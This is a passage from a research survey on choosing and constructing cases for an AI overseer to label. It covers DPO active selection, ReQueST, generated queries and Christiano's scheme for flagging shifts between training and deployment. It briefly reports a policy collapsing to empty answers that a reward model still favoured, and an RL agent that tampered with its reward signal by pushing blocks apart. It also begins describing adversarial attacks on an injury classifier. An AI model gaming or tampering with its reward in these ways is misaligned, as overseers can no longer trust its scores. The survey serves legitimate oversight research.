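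Here $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $a$ to request $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. DPO adjusts the policy until these rewards predict the labelled choices under the Bradley–Terry formula.

The selection rule follows Muldrew and colleagues. The program first keeps the requests for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy. It then picks the candidate answer pairs for those requests with the largest difference in implicit reward. The baseline picks pairs at random.

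Oh and colleagues tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on requests about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using 10,000 examples for each setting. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels in place of people, and the same kind of judge determined the win rate in each setting. The table shows how many of the 27 settings each method won, based on its average win rate over three runs.

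| Source of the labels | Settings | Random ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Beaver, a reward model trained for safety | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but they show no sign of a general advantage for active selection. With GPT-5 models as judges on general instructions, random selection produced win rates of 53% to 58% against the starting model. Active selection produced 49% to 52%, so those policies hardly improved.

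Active selection also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, versus 9 for random selection. This matters a lot when a model supplies the labels cheaply, but much less when a person spends three minutes on each comparison. Even if a cycle produced only one label, the extra three minutes of computing would usually cost less than the overseer's time, although the overseer might have to wait for the next question.

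The one possible benefit of active selection was stability. In some runs, the policy lost general ability while its win rate stayed high or rose. In one Gemma-2B run, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, yet the Beaver reward model scored the empty answers higher than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. To detect this, Oh and colleagues also tested each policy on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with Beaver's labels, accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 percentage points under random selection and rose by 0.06 under active selection. With DeBERTa's labels, it fell by 12.35 points under random selection and 0.39 under active selection.

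These averages depend on very few runs. The Beaver result under random selection has a standard deviation of 15.90 points over three runs, about what one run with a 28-point loss and two normal runs would give. Active selection also collapsed in places. With DeBERTa's labels on general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random selection. Across all 27 settings, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six settings with random selection and three with active selection, a difference chance could easily produce. The affirmative nudge might prevent such collapses with less effort, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

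### Large gaps or near-ties

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many selection rules under the same conditions. For each request, 30 language models from 12 families wrote responses, so the candidates varied much more in quality than 16 answers from one model. An ensemble predicted each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. Each rule then chose one pair of responses per request. A large language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one in each pair with the higher average counted as preferred.

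The researchers used each finished set of pairs to fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters by DPO, and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. They also used each set to train a separate reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as significant if they are at least 0.008 for fine-tuned models or 0.02 for reward models.

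| How the program chose the pair | Responses judged per request | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that might be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that might be the best and one that might be the worst (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that the uncertainty allows (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
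| Best and worst of all 30 after judging them | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters against Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuned models performed worse when trained on the most uncertain pairs than when trained on random ones. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that select pairs with large differences in quality, did far better. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim of one-sixth of the annotations. Active selection reduced the number of annotations less for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

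The rule in the last row assumes that the larger Qwen model always gives the better answer, so it uses no judge, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. This makes the fine-tuning result hard to interpret as a result about human labels. A language model can evidently learn a lot from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, even when it is predictable which is better. An overseer's label on such a pair gives almost no information about what the overseer thinks. The reward model column is more relevant to learning what the overseer would approve. In that column, the Qwen rule did much worse than random selection, and DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.061, three times the threshold for significance.

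*ActiveUltraFeedback* recommends pairs with a large predicted gap, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends pairs that are nearly tied. The second paper has a different goal, which is to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair. For that goal, the exact size of the gap doesn't matter if the winner can be predicted with confidence. The program should therefore select pairs whose winner is still in doubt, and it scores each pair by subtracting the predicted gap from the uncertainty about that gap.

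Write $d$ for the size of the predicted gap and $u$ for the uncertainty. DeltaUCB ranks pairs by $d+u$, and the near-tie rule ranks them by $u-d$. In the earlier example, the assistant could answer a late refund request with the refund, store credit or a joke. If $u$ is the sum of the two rewards' standard deviations, the rules score the pairs as follows:

| Pair | Gap $d$ | Uncertainty $u$ | Large-gap score $d+u$ | Near-tie score $u-d$ |
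|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund or joke | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Refund or store credit | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

DeltaUCB would ask the overseer to compare the refund with the joke, while the near-tie rule would ask them to compare it with store credit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the overseer would prefer the refund to the joke 99% of the time but to store credit only 55% of the time. The comparison with the joke therefore gives a clean training example, and the comparison with store credit tests something the developer doesn't already know.

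*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* includes a proof that the near-tie rule can save many labels. Let $d$ now be the number of separate comparisons, each testing a different feature. The true reward difference is 1 in all but one of them and a small $\varepsilon$ in the last. Under a standard design that evens out the uncertainty, all of them keep getting labeled until the hardest is settled, so the number of labels needed grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. Under the near-tie rule, labeling of the easy ones stops early, and the total falls to about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these formulas give 10,000 and 200, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

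The saving in labels comes from counting every wrongly predicted winner as equally bad. If an assistant picks the worse of two answers but their rewards differ by only 0.1, preventing that mistake may not be worth half the label budget.

The paper also includes a test on human preferences, using Anthropic's collection of human choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. The test trains only a final reward layer on a frozen Gemma 2 model. The program requests labels in batches of 50, and the results are averaged over 50 runs. The near-tie rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later, while choosing the pairs nearest 50% started slowly and caught up.

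In a further test, the reward model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new requests, and two larger reward models judged its picks. On average, the near-tie rule did better than every other method at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. The paper shows these results in graphs and does not state how many labels the rule saved.

### Other evidence on reward models

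In their simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik also measured how well reward models predict choices, running each task 12 times. Choosing cases by information gain was significantly better than choosing randomly with three of their five ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble and two approximations of the full uncertainty. Dropout showed no improvement. Their own method showed an average improvement of 0.01 (p = 0.077), and they concluded that active selection did about as well as random selection but not better.

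A program generated these labels from known rewards and flipped about 5% to 10% of them. All five methods predicted crowd labels poorly, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether choosing cases would help with one consistent overseer. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor predictions to differences between people that a single reward function can't represent.

A reward model that predicts preferences better also doesn't always produce a better policy. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the actively learned reward models, the policies performed about equally well, even though some of the models had been better at predicting preferences.

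Gleave and Irving's experiment, the other main test on human labels, found no significant gain from choosing cases rather than picking them at random. They fine-tuned the whole language model, and their uncertainty estimates correlated only weakly with its errors. When the language model is frozen and only a single reward layer is trained, the program can calculate the uncertainty almost exactly, provided the features are adequate. This might explain why the results differ, but nobody has compared the two kinds of reward model on the same human labels.

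### Which explanations the evidence supports

Selection may help a reward model and still hurt a policy that trains directly on the chosen pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* provides the best-controlled evidence for this, because it used the same pairs and the same judge for both models. Compared with random selection, InfoMax lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 0.030, well above the threshold of 0.008. It raised the reward model's score by 0.019, just below the threshold of 0.02. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a close comparison between two good answers gives a policy a weak and noisy signal.

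This is consistent with the difference between Asghari and colleagues, who trained the policy through a reward model, and Oh and colleagues, who did not. A reward model can also apply what it learned from one label to many unlabelled responses. In Asghari and colleagues' online procedure, the reward model scored all 16 responses to each request. The policy then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, along with responses to a second batch of requests that the rater never saw. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, which worked better than offline training but much worse than their online procedure. That result shows that the reward model helps, but not whether selection still helps without one.

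The selection scores in those two studies also measured different things. Oh and colleagues used entropy, which is high when the policy has many ways to answer. A request for a poem would score highly even if the developer knew exactly what the overseer likes in poems. An ensemble's variance measures how much its members' predictions of the rater's preferences differ.

Their rule also favours large gaps in reward, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, without similar gains. One likely reason is that the gap comes from the policy itself. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule can't rank the pairs. Later, DPO weights each pair by

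$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is the difference in implicit reward in favour of the labelled winner. The weight is 0.5 when the difference is zero and only 0.05 when it is 3. A pair with a large gap therefore teaches the policy little unless the label contradicts it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate ensemble predicted the gaps, and DPO began only after the data was complete, so every pair started with a weight of 0.5. This explanation follows from the formulas, but none of the studies tested it.

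The experiments also differ in whether the program may skip requests. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues asked for a judgment on every request and chose only which two responses to compare, so their random and active versions covered the same topics. The rule in Oh and colleagues' study drops requests with low entropy, so it can concentrate its labels on a narrow or unusual group. Gleave and Irving's program could also skip posts. Skipping isn't always harmful, though, because the near-tie rule also chooses among requests and it beat random selection.

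A team that can label 100 of the assistant's 100,000 daily requests still has to decide which 100 to look at, and that decision is separate from picking a pair of responses to each one. The tenfold saving doesn't apply to the choice of requests, which Asghari and colleagues leave to future work. Their way of choosing pairs also needs 16 responses to a request, and users would never receive most of those responses.

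Oh and colleagues instead suggest that a well-trained policy already produces informative pairs, so random selection works well enough. They did not test this by varying only the pool of responses. It can't be the whole reason, since Asghari and colleagues also took their candidates from the current policy and still reported a gain. Model size is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the models were close in size, at 7 and 9 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues caution, though, that their result may not hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

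Poor labels don't seem to explain their negative result. They varied the judge from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and random selection did better in all six settings with the strongest judges. But nobody has tested whether the positive result from Asghari and colleagues holds when people replace the simulated rater. Noise in human labels could greatly reduce the benefit, especially if it is worst on the pairs that the ensemble picks.

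### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would start from one language model, one set of requests and 16 responses to each request. Half the runs would train a reward model and half would use DPO. Within each half, some runs would train on random pairs and others on the pairs with the highest ensemble variance. In the DPO runs, the ensemble would choose pairs but not supply rewards. If choosing by variance helped only in the runs with a reward model, the training method would explain much of the conflict. If it helped in both, the entropy-and-margin score would be the more likely reason for the negative result.

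Two more experiments would answer most of the remaining questions. The first would add a baseline that discards pairs with the same meaning and picks at random from the rest, to test whether the ensemble does more than remove duplicates. In the second, the program would choose the requests but pick the pair for each at random, to test the decision that an overseer with a small budget faces. In every case, the most useful number to report is how many random labels it takes to match a given number of chosen ones.

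The same comparison should then be repeated with labels from people. At 100 a day, 20,000 labels would take the assistant's overseer 200 days, so this part would have to use fewer, perhaps 2,000 for each method. People should also judge the finished policies, because a reward model that scored empty answers higher would give a misleading result. If people prefer one policy's answers 53% of the time, about 2,200 head-to-head judgments give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each method also needs more than three training runs, since one collapsed run can change the average by 9 points.

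## Generating new cases for the overseer to judge

In the previous section's experiments, a program chose cases from a pool of requests that users had sent or responses that a model had written, so it could not choose a case missing from the pool. Suppose every refund request above €1,000 in the assistant's log came with a receipt, and the overseer approved them all. These labels are equally consistent with a rule that grants any large refund and a rule that grants one only with a receipt. If the reward models in an ensemble are evenly split between the two rules, they still agree on every case in the log, so no logged case has any information gain. They would disagree on a request for €1,200 without a receipt, and the overseer's answer would provide one bit of information. The developer can wait for a user to send such a request or write one.

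*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train that will otherwise hit people. Usually one track is empty, or the train is already heading for the smaller group. In either case, a person who wants to save the most lives makes the same choice as a person who refuses to cause a death by diverting the train. Their choices differ only when the train is heading for the larger group and the other track isn't empty. An overseer can judge a description of that situation without waiting for it to happen. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know whether the overseer objects to sending a customer's bank details to a stranger shouldn't wait until the assistant has done it.

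Constructed cases can't replace the log, though, because they don't show how often a situation occurs. A constructed case also had no chance of appearing in a random sample of the agent's decisions, so the developer has to leave it out when estimating the failure rate. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a related proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires a low error rate on the cases that actually occur. The earlier search for a refund threshold assumed that refunds were spread evenly. If nearly all of them lay within 0.001 of the threshold, ten halvings would leave most of them in doubt. The assistant's log shows where the refunds lie without requiring any labels, so it makes sense to use it together with constructed cases.

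### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

Query synthesis works well when a machine or a laboratory supplies the answers. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, used it to learn the behaviour of artificial target networks, which classified every input exactly. They had first tried the usual training method on random examples, but with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, 150 hours of computing produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data. Settles describes a robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, choosing a mutant and a growth medium and observing whether the mutant grew. The materials for its experiments cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments.

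In 1992, Baum and Lang tried query synthesis on handwritten digits, with people giving the answers. Much like the refund search, a halving search between images starts with a picture of a 5 and a picture of a 7. The program constructs an image halfway between them and asks which digit it shows. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question showed a random-looking blur, and that people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

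Many of the images weren't digits at all, a problem a program could avoid by constructing only realistic ones. But realistic images could still produce label noise, because people are inconsistent about where a familiar concept ends, as Angluin and colleagues note from studies in psychology. For example, people could give different answers for a realistic digit between a 5 and a 7.

Angluin and colleagues proved that a program can efficiently learn rules made of alternative sets of conditions, such as "approve if there is a receipt and the purchase is recent, or if the item is defective", even if the person it asks may answer "I don't know". The proof requires someone to supply a counterexample whenever the program proposes a wrong rule. It also lets the program classify the "I don't know" cases either way, on the grounds that the answer doesn't matter if a person can't tell. That is reasonable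 for blurred digits, but an overseer who can't tell whether an action is safe may want the agent to avoid it.

The developer therefore has to balance how informative a case is against how easy it is to judge. The most informative case is often one that nobody has seen, while a case that closely resembles those in the log is easy to judge but may add little information.

### ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues' method, reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), makes this trade-off explicit. It constructs trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

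1. The developer lets an agent act at random in a training environment and fits a generative model to the results. One part of it produces plausible starting states. Another part, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. A program uses the generative model to construct a hypothetical trajectory for each of four aims.
3. The overseer labels every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
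4. The developer retrains an ensemble of reward models on all the labels, and the program constructs new trajectories. This continues until the overseer is satisfied with what the reward model rates as good and bad.
5. Only then does the developer deploy the agent. It plans ahead by using the dynamics model to find actions with a high predicted reward.

In the second step, the program looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

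$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The program searches for a trajectory $\tau$ with a high total $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $J$ is the selection score for one of the aims, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of realism. Suppose a strange trajectory has a score of 0.9 and a log-probability of −20, while an ordinary one has 0.5 and −5. With $\lambda=0.01$ the totals are 0.70 and 0.45, so the strange one ranks higher. With $\lambda=0.1$ they are −1.1 and 0, so the ordinary one does. The program adjusts a trajectory's states and actions in small steps that increase the total, so it doesn't need to generate and rank a large pool.

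The four aims produce different questions, as these examples from a car-racing game show:

| What the program maximises | What the label can correct | Constructed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Uncertain predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good | The car follows the road and makes a turn |
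| Negative predicted reward | A lack of unsafe examples | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Distance from labelled trajectories | Gaps in the training data | The car stands still |

Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement by the average divergence between each model's prediction and the ensemble's mean, which is mathematically the same as the information gain in BALD. This score doesn't detect mistakes that all the models share, but maximising predicted reward can expose some of them. If the whole ensemble wrongly rates some behaviour as excellent, the program will tend to construct it and show it to the overseer. The overseer could still never see a behaviour that every model wrongly rates as mediocre.

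The ReQueST experiments used three tasks, with a program that knew the right answers as the overseer. In the first, a classifier was trained in an environment containing only the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4. In the second, an agent moved across a square map towards a goal, starting far from a trap in training but close to it in the test. The third was the racing game, with the same conditions in training and testing. The comparison methods collected behaviour by acting in the training environment, either at random or by following the current reward model.

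ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of the other methods. On the map, its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The other methods' reward models recognised none, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time. The first labelled trajectories led up and to the right towards the goal, so ReQueST's reward model wrongly predicted that going farther in that direction would be even better. ReQueST corrected this mistake before deployment by constructing positions in the far corner, which the simulated overseer labelled neutral.

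Much of this advantage comes from being able to ask about cases that the other methods rarely or never encountered. ReQueST could put the agent anywhere on the map, and its generative model had trained on images of all ten digits. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and map tasks under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and in some cases worse. A fairer test of the four aims compared ReQueST with a baseline that sampled randomly from the same generative model. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline on the digits and the map and did significantly better in the racing game, so choosing what to construct also helped.

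A moderate weight on realism, $\lambda$, worked best for the digits, and a weight of zero worked best on the map, which the researchers had designed to favour unrealistic questions. In the racing game, even a large $\lambda$ produced incomprehensible trajectories, so the researchers had to start each one from a real state and make it follow the dynamics model exactly.

The researchers also removed one aim at a time. Removing disagreement reduced performance on the digits and the map. Removing low predicted reward reduced it most in the racing game, where unsafe states were otherwise rare. Novelty helped with the digits at first but later wasted labels on images that all looked alike. These results rest on three runs per method, and the simulated overseer could label any trajectory correctly, however strange it looked. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether people would have understood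 the questions.

### Human judges and a learned simulator

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this with paid contractors. An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples in a 3D arena. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two blocks set the reward signal that an ordinary agent would receive, so touching the blocks counted as tampering.

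Random exploration would have included many falls, so people explored the arena instead, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay safe. The researchers trained a dynamics model on these recordings to predict future video frames. Contractors then watched clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each one, showing how good the situation was at every moment on a scale from −1 to 1. The human work was divided like this:

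| Task | Amount | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely | 15,000 trajectories | 160 |
| Judging clips of random behaviour | 500 clips | 8 |
| Judging constructed clips | 200 clips | 2 |

Half the constructed clips maximised predicted reward and half minimised it. The researchers left out the other two aims.

In the version with the cliff edge, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell off at least 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors while exploring. Leaving recordings of these falls out of the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety. In the version with the blocks, only the ReQueST agent could do the task. The standard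 agent collected hardly any apples. It pushed the blocks apart instead, which kept its reward signal permanently high.

People could evidently judge the generated video well enough for this to work. Drawing curves mattered a great deal, because agents trained with only the labels good, unsafe and neutral barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so "good" labels were scarce. A hand-written bonus also helped the agents trained on curves by rewarding them when an apple disappeared at close range.

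The experiment provides less evidence about the value of constructing clips. Performance levelled off after about 250 judged clips, and the main results don't compare the 200 constructed clips with 200 more random ones. About 94% of the human time went into the simulator. A developer can spread this work across several tasks by reusing the simulator in the same environment, but has to build it before asking the overseer the first question.

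Rahtz and colleagues also point out that people must be able to recognise danger in a clip, preferably before the damage happens. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are few near-misses to learn from. More capable systems might also tamper in ways that people don't recognise, and showing people a clip of it wouldn't help.

### Pairs of driving trajectories

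Constructed cases can also be comparisons. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a program constructs two driving trajectories and a person chooses the one they prefer. The program keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and each answer removes some of them or makes them less likely. It optimises the two trajectories so that the answer removes as much of the distribution as possible.

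Suppose a driver cares about speed and about the gap to the car in front. The reward is $\cos\theta$ times the speed plus $\sin\theta$ times the gap, where $\theta$ is an angle from 0° to 90° that sets the balance between them. The driver compares two trajectories, one faster by 1 unit and the other with a gap larger by 1 unit. The driver prefers the faster one if $\theta$ is below 45°, so if all angles are equally likely, either answer removes half the possibilities. If the driver chooses the faster one, the next pair should divide the remaining range at 22.5°. Since $\tan 22.5^\circ$ is about 0.41, the faster trajectory in that pair should be faster by only 0.41 units, with the same difference in the gap. A pool of recorded drives might not contain a pair with that exact trade-off, but a program can construct one.

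The trajectories must obey the physics of the car, which corresponds to ReQueST's strictest setting for realism. In simulated driving, this method converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose or didn't construct their questions. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions needed and ran a study with people.

People may be unable to answer a question even when the cases are physically realistic. If both differences in the example were a hundred times smaller, the pair would still divide the angles in half, but nobody would see a difference between the drives. To avoid such questions, a program needs to model human error realistically or require a minimum visible difference between the drives.

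ReQueST can learn a more complex reward model from images, while this method gets at most one bit from each answer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) consider comparisons alone very inefficient for that reason, so they combine them with demonstrations of the desired behaviour in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Demonstrations in robotics are often poor, but even a poor one can give the program a sensible place to start constructing questions.

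### Cases and questions from a language model

For text, a language model can serve as the generative model, and people can usually read the cases it writes. *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis* describes an experiment where a human annotator labelled constructed sentences as positive or negative. Constructing sentences could work better than other selection methods for the same annotation time.

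In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let a language model write the questions as well as the cases, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and asked it for the question whose answer would reveal most about what the person wants. They tried three versions, in which GPT-4 wrote concrete edge cases, general yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. They then prompted GPT-4 to read the conversation and predict how the person would judge new cases.

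One task was to learn when a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 wrote a case in which someone who isn't in immediate physical need steals from a large corporation to feed their family. The person replied that stealing to feed the family was probably fine but stealing to get back at the corporation would be a problem. This answer showed that the thief's motive mattered, while a yes or no would have settled only that case. Participants could answer as fully as they liked in all three versions.

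The other tasks were recommending articles and deciding which strings look like valid e-mail addresses. In total, 388 people took part for up to five minutes each, with 19 to 31 for each combination of task and method. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. For the article task, other groups labelled random examples or examples chosen from different clusters in a pool.

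All three versions predicted people's judgments better than GPT-4 did with no information about those people. The improvement was statistically significant for articles and bread, but for e-mail addresses it was significant only with edge cases. GATE also beat written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final predictions, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that favoured faster learning. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in every task, although the difference for bread could be due to chance. For articles, GATE methods, especially open-ended questions, significantly outperformed labelling examples from the pool.

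The selection rule probably didn't cause the pool's poor result, since Li and colleagues found no significant difference between random, uncertain and diverse examples in exploratory tests with simulated people. A more likely cause is that a question about hobbies covers more topics than a judgment on one article. Edge cases may suit e-mail addresses better because people's rules for them have exact boundaries that they don't think of until they see an example. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Written descriptions made predictions for e-mail addresses slightly worse than having no information, though the difference may be noise.

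Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less. A model that writes the questions can also influence the answers, so the researchers needed to check whether the conversation had changed people's preferences. They saw no such effect in participants' answers to the test cases.

The assistant's overseer needs more than five minutes to compare two pairs of long answers, so even modest gains from five minutes of questions would be valuable. But the study tested predictions of each person's own tastes in simple tasks, using a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggested that larger models might ask better questions, and much stronger models have since appeared.

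GATE also has no selection score. It instructs GPT-4 to be informative but doesn't check whether it succeeds. Li and colleagues propose combining free-form generation with explicit measures of uncertainty. A developer could have a language model write 50 refund requests, discard those that look unlike real ones, and give the overseer the request with the highest information gain. This would resemble ReQueST, with the language model keeping the requests realistic while the ensemble scores them.

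### Preparing for tomorrow's cases

All these methods construct cases to learn the overseer's preferences faster. Paul Christiano had a different reason in Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*. Under counterfactual oversight, the overseer keeps judging random decisions while the system operates, which fails if the overseer can no longer judge them well. Christiano therefore looked for a way to finish each day's training in the morning and let the system work unsupervised for the rest of the day.

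The *actor* makes the decisions by predicting what action the overseer would recommend in each situation. On the morning of day 30, the developer trains it on observations from earlier days with the overseer's labels, and tags each one "day 30". Observations during the day get the same tag, so the actor is supposed to respond to each as the overseer would have if it had come up in that morning's training.

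But some observations reveal when they were made. A screenshot may include a calendar showing the 30th, when no training data could have come from that day. Christiano describes an actor that receives an observation tagged 29 November, although the position of the sun shows that it is the 30th. The actor might try to predict a label from the next morning, or conclude that it is wrong about the sun. Christiano isn't sure what it should do. The date stands for more important differences, such as the arrival of more capable AI systems that change how people behave.

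To detect such differences, Christiano adds a *distinguisher*, a model that estimates whether an observation comes from training or from actual use, which he calls the test data. If it is more than 99% sure of the latter, the system stops and warns the user. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, an ideal distinguisher would assign an observation $x$ the probability

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)+p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

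This exceeds 0.99 when $x$ is more than 99 times as likely in use as in training. For all other observations, the ratio is at most 99. An actor that makes mistakes on 0.01% of the training data can therefore make unflagged mistakes on at most about 1% of the day's observations. In practice, the actor might detect a difference that the distinguisher misses. Christiano reduces this risk by training the actor on data one day older, so that it doesn't have more information than the distinguisher.

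A good distinguisher would reject every observation with a calendar in it, which would make the system useless. The next component, the *synthesizer*, therefore constructs observations that look as if they came from the day ahead. The distinguisher estimates how likely each one is to be test data, and the synthesizer gets more reward for higher estimates. The overseer labels these observations in the morning, and they join the training data for both the actor and the distinguisher. If the distinguisher learns to spot constructed observations, it will classify them as training data and the synthesizer will get less reward, so the synthesizer has to make them realistic. It can start from an old observation and change only the necessary details, such as the date on the calendar.

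Some details are impossible to predict. In Christiano's example, the pope publishes a message every morning with the date and a cryptographic signature that nobody can forge in advance. A *censor* therefore removes parts of each real observation before the actor sees it. It removes just enough for the distinguisher to assign at least a 1% probability that the observation came from training. With the signature removed, the synthesizer can produce a convincing message by editing an old one.

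In a more general version, the censor can also summarise an observation or replace it with a description, so counting the removed parts no longer measures how much useful information is lost. The overseer can't compare the filtered version with the original either, because nobody has the day's real data in the morning. Christiano proposes that the overseer instead compare pairs of filtered versions made by the synthesizer and say which seems more useful. Another model, the evaluator, learns to predict these choices, and the censor is trained to produce versions that the evaluator rates highly.

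Christiano proposes also rewarding the synthesizer for producing observations that might plausibly occur and that the actor would handle badly. Unlike emphasising hard examples in existing data, this can reveal problems that haven't happened yet. He wants cases that the actor could learn to handle, because labels would be wasted on cases that are merely difficult. To identify learnable cases, the developer could ask the overseer whether the actor should have done better, or check whether a little training on similar cases quickly improves the actor. Cases should rank higher when the situation is more probable and the mistake more serious. For the assistant, a plausible request that might make it reveal bank details would rank above a bizarre one that might make it misspell a name.

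Christiano calls the scheme "not very good" and offers it as evidence that there is no fundamental obstacle. He mainly doubts whether the synthesizer can anticipate the next day's data without so much filtering that the actor loses information it needs. Suppose a shop launches a product this morning and a customer wants to return it after opening it. If the censor removes the product's name, the overseer can judge an equivalent request in advance. But if the product is a medicine, the overseer needs to know its name.

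He also said that the general form of filtering was completely outlandish for the learning techniques of the time, and that the synthesizer and censor had extraordinarily complex roles. Language models have made parts of these roles much easier, since they can change a date in a request or summarise it without the product's name. But the roles still require predicting how new AI systems will change what users ask for. Arbital adds that if a system builds up a memory as it works, the synthesizer would have to construct a plausible memory along with each observation. An assistant's memory of a long conversation is much harder to invent than a single refund request.

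## Searching for failures and for gaps in written rules

A developer can construct a hard case to learn what the overseer thinks of something new, or to catch the assistant doing something the overseer would obviously reject. The two kinds of case look alike but need different follow-up.

Suppose the assistant's written rules require it to issue refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and never to let a gift giver find out that the gift was returned. A woman asks for a refund on a scarf from her aunt. Crediting the aunt's card would reveal the return, and paying the woman would break the rule about cards. More training can't resolve this conflict, because there is no correct answer to train on yet. The overseer has to decide, and if the reward models are evenly and confidently split, that decision provides nearly a full bit of information.

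Suppose a stranger claims to be a customer's brother, and the assistant gives him the customer's bank details. The overseer would clearly disapprove. If a predictor is rightly 99.9% sure of that, the overseer's label adds only about 0.01 bits of information on average, and an engineer could write it from the rules. The assistant mainly needs training on many similar requests. Labels are still useful for confirming that each constructed request really is a failure, since the brother might be an authorised user of the account, and for correcting the reward model if it rates the disclosure highly.

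A bad answer can mean that the assistant failed to follow clear rules or that the rules have a gap. An easy way to tell which is to have two people who know the rules judge the case separately. If they give the same answer for the same reason, the assistant probably needs training. If they cite different rules, the case should go to the overseer.

### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) searched for failures that people could easily recognise. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. A classifier had to block every added sentence that introduced an injury to a character, and any it missed counted as a catastrophe. Contractors labelled the excerpts, and the researchers treated "Unsure" labels as injuries during training.

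After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand. They could submit one if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05.
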